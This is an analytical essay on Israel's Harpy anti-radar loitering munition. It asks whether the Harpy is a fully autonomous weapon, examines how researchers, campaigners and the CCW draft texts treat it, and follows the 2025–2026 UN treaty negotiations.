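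The most likely explanation is that writers attributed the Harpy's behaviour to its successor, the Harop. The two share a manufacturer, a launcher and, in some writing, a name. Alternatively, IAI may have sold some Harops with a radar seeker, or may now prefer not to advertise an autonomous mode it once offered. Public sources don't rule out either possibility. SIPRI credits the Harop with an autonomous mode but reports no use of it, and notes that Azerbaijan reportedly kept a person in the loop when it used Harops in 2016.

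A careful writer would therefore leave the Harop out of any list of weapons that choose their own targets, or mark it as disputed. Without the Harop, SIPRI's list of four is reduced to the Orbiter 1K and two versions of the Harpy.

### Taiwan's Chien Hsiang

The Chien Hsiang resembles the Harpy more closely than any other weapon in either survey. Taiwan's state weapons developer, the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, showed it in 2017 and began production in late 2019. It reportedly works much as the Harpy does, including breaking off its attack if the radar stops transmitting, and defence writers call it a near-copy. The institute's officials call the resemblance "coincidental", and the institute would not comment on whether IAI had helped.

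As of early 2023, Taiwan expected to receive 104 of the munitions by 2025 and to bring them into service later. Watts and Bode give a range of 1,000 km, an endurance of five hours and a budget of about $2.5 billion. That is about $24 million per munition, which is hard to believe for a small expendable drone. Either the money covered much more than these 104 munitions or one of the figures is wrong.

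The entry is also more tentative than the one for the Harpy. The Chien Hsiang can "possibly" detect and attack radars without direct human supervision, but it has cameras as well as a radar seeker, so an operator may be able to check the target first. If it can attack without supervision, the Harpy is no longer unique. But because both weapons attack radars, a second example would support Scharre's suggestion that radars are unusually well suited to autonomous attack. It would not show that such weapons were spreading to other kinds of target.

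### Why Bode and Watts worry about the other weapons

Bode and Watts distinguish the Harpy from most of the weapons in their catalogue. Manufacturers say that the newer munitions need a person to approve each strike. Where that is true, a human decision rather than a sensor reading triggers the strike, and Bode and Watts accept that such weapons do not fit neatly into the category of autonomous weapons.

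Watts and Bode nonetheless argue that human control is eroding across the whole group. Many of the newer munitions seem to have a latent ability to attack alone, which a government could start to use under the pressure of war. Even when a person approves the strike, that person may be a frightened soldier with a tablet near the front line, who has seconds to check the target the software has marked. Research on automation has found that people in such positions tend to trust the machine too much. One operator may also have to supervise several munitions at once. They fear that control will become "more nominal than meaningful", and that each army that accepts this will make it seem normal to others.

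This argument is plausible, but much of it is inference. Bode and Watts examine the use of loitering munitions in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, but acknowledge that public sources contain little information about how much control operators really have. Without that information, nobody can measure whether operators' control has declined.

Their argument about area applies with full force only to a munition that attacks without an operator's approval. They point out that an anti-personnel or anti-armour munition may strike anywhere within a radius of up to 50 km, and that nobody knows at launch where it will hit. If an operator approves each strike, somebody knows the location before the attack, and the uncertainty at launch matters much less. The argument therefore fits the Harpy better than most of the weapons in the catalogue, although the Harpy's targets are the kind that worry them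 least. They argue that an armoured vehicle is very unlikely to be in civilian use, while a person's status can change, and the same reasoning covers an air defence radar.

Bode and Watts go beyond SIPRI's case studies and call for a binding treaty, but it is unclear how their proposals would apply to the Harpy. They ask states to keep direct, real-time human assessment of every targeting decision, which is impossible with a Harpy that has no data link. Yet they also propose limits on where autonomous loitering munitions may operate, for how long and against what, and a Harpy hunting air defence radars in open country could comply with all of these. If the requirement for human assessment has no exceptions, such a Harpy would be illegal under the treaty, and there would be little left for the other limits to regulate.

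## Human Rights Watch and PAX

The Harpy is more awkward for campaigners than for Scharre or SIPRI, because the campaign against autonomous weapons began by asking governments to ban something that nobody had yet. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, the first major report on the subject by a nongovernmental organisation. In the accompanying press release, Human Rights Watch described fully autonomous weapons as "future weapons" that would choose and fire on targets without human intervention. It said that they "do not yet exist", but that armies had already deployed precursors and many experts expected full autonomy within 20 to 30 years. The two organisations wanted a treaty that would absolutely prohibit developing, producing or using such weapons.

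*Losing Humanity* briefly mentions the Harpy, which had by then been in service for about 20 years, as one of the precursors to fully autonomous weapons. It describes the Harpy as a cross between a drone and a cruise missile that flies itself to a patrol area, looks for hostile radar signals and destroys the source. That description would also fit a weapon that chooses and fires on targets without human intervention.

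The same problem appears a few months later in Heyns's (2013) UN report, *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. Heyns asked states to adopt national moratoria on what he called lethal autonomous robotics. He used the Pentagon's definition, which he noted Human Rights Watch also endorsed. Seven paragraphs later he wrote that robots with full lethal autonomy "have not yet been deployed". He then listed six systems with "various degrees of autonomy and lethality", including the Harpy, which he called a "'Fire-and-Forget' autonomous weapon system".

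Heyns did not explain why the Harpy fell short of his definition. His only source on the weapon was a website about Israeli weapons, and he said that all six systems were in use, although he described two of them as prototypes. So the list looks like a quick survey rather than a considered judgement about each weapon. Human Rights Watch's *US: Take Lead Against Lethal Robotic Weapons* (2013) nevertheless repeated his statement that nobody had deployed full lethal autonomy, and the organisation's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) still treated fully autonomous weapons as nonexistent.

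### Can a ban still be pre-emptive?

Steve Goose, who directed Human Rights Watch's arms division, argued in 2012 that governments had to act before killer robots "show up in national arsenals", because countries that have invested in a weapon are harder to persuade to give it up. If the Harpy is fully autonomous, such weapons entered national arsenals in the early 1990s, and at least five countries now own them.

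This means that the 2012 claim was wrong by the campaigners' own definition, and that a ban would require some governments to give up weapons they already have. By Goose's reasoning, those governments will resist. None of this defeats the case for a ban, because the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions also outlawed weapons that armies already had in large numbers. Human Rights Watch campaigned for both treaties.

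Campaigners could make three replies. One, made in *Losing Humanity*, is that the Harpy is only a precursor. This reply would need a stricter definition of autonomy, and Heyns offers a possible one. He distinguishes autonomous systems, which can function in an open and unstructured environment, from automatic ones such as household appliances, which work in a predictable setting. The Harpy's software deals only with radio signals, a very simple environment, so someone could call it automatic. But the battlefield below is as open as any other, and simple software does not make it easier to predict who will be standing next to the radar.

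Heyns also weakens this reply when he writes that if a machine works too fast for its supervisor to override it, people are in practice out of the loop and the machine is effectively a lethal autonomous robot. If a defensive gun with a nominal supervisor can qualify, a Harpy with no supervisor would seem to qualify too. A definition strict enough to exclude the Harpy would resemble the old British one, which no weapon in service met.

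The reply that the Harpy attacks radars and not people is better. Human Rights Watch's main legal objection in 2012 was that machines could not adequately tell soldiers from civilians, and it also worried that they would feel no compassion for their victims. An air defence radar is a military object that can be identified by its transmissions, and the concern about compassion doesn't apply to an object. The legal objection about proportionality still applies. An attacker has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. A Harpy can't do this, so the crew has to do it before launch, for a radar they may not know about.

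However, anyone who finds the Harpy tolerable because of what it targets must accept that selecting targets without a person is not wrong in itself, and that a ban on every weapon that does so is too broad.

The last reply is that people have already limited the Harpy's area and target type. Heyns's view is compatible with this reply, since he thought autonomous weapons might satisfy the law in some settings, such as a system that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield. But every weapon has some limits. A Harpy that searches a small patch of desert for half an hour and one that searches a province for nine hours both have a preset area and a list of radars. The reply therefore helps only if campaigners are willing to say how tight the limits must be, and that calls for regulation rather than a ban.

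### PAX and the manufacturer's word

PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, looked at particular weapons more closely. *Where to draw the line* (Slijper, 2017) surveyed weapons with varying degrees of automation, and PAX paid a technical consultancy, Armament Research Services, to review the facts. The first entry, on the Harpy, lists a 15 kg warhead, a nine-hour flight time and the five usual buyers, but not Chile. It also mentions Taiwan's apparent copy of the weapon.

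Under "Automation", the entry only quotes IAI, which calls the Harpy a "'fire and forget' autonomous weapon" that detects, attacks and destroys radar emitters. Two pages earlier, Slijper warns that some manufacturers inaccurately call their products autonomous when "automated" would be more precise, and vice versa. He uses "automated" for weapons over which a person keeps meaningful control, and "autonomous" for those that operate independently. He doesn't say which term fits the Harpy, having stated in advance that PAX "does not draw conclusions" from the levels of human control it describes.

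That restraint is reasonable in a survey based on public sources, but it means that writers who cite PAX as evidence for the Harpy's autonomy are indirectly citing IAI.

The Harpy also fits badly with the rest of the paper. Slijper writes that campaigners worry about a future in which the "man-in-the-loop" present in existing weapon systems is removed, and PAX wanted a pre-emptive ban. The definition of loitering munitions that he quotes refers to cameras and to a "targeter" who has time to decide when and what to strike. The Harpy has neither, so Slijper's first example is an exception both to his account of existing weapons and to the definition printed directly above it.

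### From the Harpy to the Mini Harpy

In *Slippery Slope* (2019), a later report on arms companies, PAX placed the Mini Harpy among the weapons that risk crossing the line. The Mini Harpy also appears in *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, a survey published in December 2021 by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of Stop Killer Robots (the campaign's current name). The survey is sometimes attributed to PAX.

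There were good reasons to switch to the Mini Harpy. IAI had just unveiled it in 2019, which made it a better warning about the arms industry than a weapon designed in the 1980s. An operator can also use the Mini Harpy's camera to attack a much wider range of targets than the Harpy can, and if software ever did this instead of the operator, the argument about radars would no longer apply.

The change also makes it easier for campaigners to argue that there is still time to act. If they use the original Harpy as their example, they have to explain why a weapon that picks its own targets has been in service for decades. They can instead say that an operator normally approves a Mini Harpy strike and that armies might stop asking for this approval.

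But the evidence is weaker for the Mini Harpy. The original Harpy has only an autonomous mode, while the Mini Harpy has two modes, and outsiders don't know which option customers bought or how they use it. PAX's warning about manufacturers' language applies more strongly here, since the claim of autonomy comes from a sales brochure and concerns an optional mode.

The IAI family is also a poor illustration of a slippery slope. The Harpy, the oldest of the three, has no human operator in the loop, the Harop added one, and the Mini Harpy can be used either way. If anything, IAI moved towards human control as data links and cameras improved, probably because customers wanted to attack targets that software could not reliably identify. The range of targets grew. A campaigner could still argue that better software will reverse the trend, but the history of these three weapons doesn't support that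 prediction.

### From one ban to two sets of rules

Human Rights Watch and its allies previously sought a single ban on all weapons that select their own targets. They now want a treaty that bans weapons that people cannot use with meaningful human control and weapons that target people, and regulates all others so that people keep such control.

Stop Killer Robots (2025) explained the logic to diplomats in Geneva that September, urging them to keep a broad definition of autonomous weapons and set both prohibitions and positive obligations within it. Campaigners can then admit that the Harpy is an autonomous weapon without having to call for its abolition, which removes most of the difficulty they had in 2012.

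Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights*, published with the Harvard clinic in April 2025, defines autonomous weapons broadly, much as the Red Cross does. It argues that they threaten the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and a remedy, as well as human dignity and the principle of non-discrimination. Most of these concerns have little to do with the Harpy. Police would have no reason to use an anti-radiation weapon against demonstrators, and a weapon that selects targets from a list of radar signals can't discriminate by race. The report is concerned with machines that judge people, and the Harpy provides no evidence for or against this concern.

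### What the CCW text would do to the Harpy

The CCW's group of governmental experts has worked since 2024, under a Dutch chair, on the elements of a possible agreement. The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Two clarifications settle most of the doubts about whether this includes the Harpy. The draft covers a weapon even if a person sets the parameters of its targets, which rules out the argument that the crew has "selected" every radar in the area. It also covers a weapon even if an army can use it merely to destroy objects.

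The draft therefore covers the Harpy, but does not seem to prohibit it absolutely. The absolute prohibition applies to weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that nobody could use lawfully, and a munition that dives only on listed air defence radars can be lawful in at least some places.

A second prohibition applies to individual attacks whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It would probably rule out a long search over a city but not a short one over open country.

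The draft then lists measures that states "should" take to preserve human judgement and control. The Harpy meets most of them:

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | The Harpy |
|---|---|
| Restrict the target types, duration, area and number of attacks | It attacks only listed radars, in a preset area, once, but may search for hours |
| Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission | The crew programs the mission before launch; the weapon does not learn |
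| Allow timely deactivation "and/or" include self-destruction | It destroys itself if it finds nothing; without a data link, nobody can call it back |
| Keep to a defined perimeter and to military objects | The crew sets the area, and air defence radars are military objects |
| Have a person assess the legal obligations, including the effects of the attack | The crew can do this only before launch, perhaps without knowing that a radar is there |

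The draft's third measure accepts either deactivation or self-destruction, so a Harpy without a data link meets it, though it would fail if both were required. The measures are also only things that states "should" do, so an army that ignored one would not clearly be breaking a rule.

The last measure in the table is the hardest for the Harpy to meet. A crew that knows the area well can make a serious judgement about the likely effects of launching it for a brief search, but after several hours that judgement may be largely out of date. In practice, the draft would regulate the Harpy mostly by discouraging the long searches that IAI advertises. It would also call for a legal review of any modification that significantly affects how the weapon identifies targets, which might include a new library of radar signals.

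The experts replaced this draft with a final report on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes the report's new definition, which adds that the weapon must be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". This gives governments only a weak argument that the Harpy isn't covered because it is a weapon against equipment. The definition concerns what a weapon can do, and a warhead that explodes above a radar can kill the crew.

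Sari worries about networks in which one sensor finds a target, another computer confirms it and a separate weapon fires. He thinks the new wording leaves it unclear which of these parts belong to the autonomous weapon. This problem does not arise with the Harpy, which carries its seeker, computer and warhead in one airframe and is therefore one of the easiest cases for the definition.

Even people who want a treaty disagree about the September report. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), regretted that the report did not reflect all the progress states had made but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. More than 70 states were willing to negotiate from the group's work, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). According to the headline of Morales's Spanish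 newspaper article *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* (2026), the UN had defined the weapons but diluted control over them. If that is right, the new text probably requires even less of a Harpy crew than the December draft did.

### What the campaigners' treaty would do

The campaigners' proposal would be stricter, but how much stricter depends on what counts as "meaningful human control". Its ban on weapons that target people wouldn't cover the Harpy. Its ban on weapons without meaningful human control would, unless a crew can have such control over a weapon that it can't recall.

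Human Rights Watch's 2020 treaty proposal, *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, treats control as a combination of factors, including an operator who understands the weapon and its surroundings, predictable technology that lets a person intervene, and limits on where, when and against what the weapon operates. The Harpy does well on predictability and limits but badly on intervention, and its operator knows less about its surroundings the longer it flies.

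If strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another, a Harpy on a short mission over a closely watched, empty area could be legal, and the treaty would regulate it. If the ability to intervene is always required, the treaty would ban any Harpy without a data link, and owners would have to fit one or scrap the weapon. The first reading seems closer to the 2020 text, but the second is closer to what many campaigners say in public about machines deciding alone. Campaigners would do well to settle which reading applies, since the Harpy's owners will certainly ask whether they can keep using it.

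### The November conference and the states that object

No treaty applies for now. The CCW's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, states will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. The CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

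Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a more detailed account of the closed talks. He works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and some of what he reports is corridor hearsay. He writes that at about two in the morning on the last day, the text still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by half past three both were gone.

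The loss of that second phrase matters for the Harpy because "prohibitions and restrictions" is diplomatic shorthand for banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. Only an agreement that does both would require anyone to decide which group the Harpy belongs to. An instrument that only restates existing law could leave the Harpy's legal status unchanged.

Israel's position on a binding treaty is harder to document than Russia's or America's. In a short news item, *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, Mills (2026) names all three countries as opponents, while the Associated Press and Løvold single out only Russia and the United States. Mills's claim fits Israel's earlier conduct, since Israel abstained when the UN General Assembly held its first vote on a resolution about autonomous weapons, in 2023. China and Turkey also abstained and India voted against,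 which leaves South Korea as the only well-documented Harpy owner that voted in favour. These governments have much larger interests in military AI than a few batteries of old anti-radar weapons, so the Harpy probably had little to do with their votes.

States that oppose a treaty usually argue that the existing law of war is enough. The Harpy is a fairly good example for them, since that law already forbids a crew to launch one where they can't limit the harm to civilians, and the weapon has been in service for over 30 years without a known scandal. But there is no confirmed case of anyone firing a Harpy in war, so that record is very weak evidence that the law would restrain a crew in wartime.
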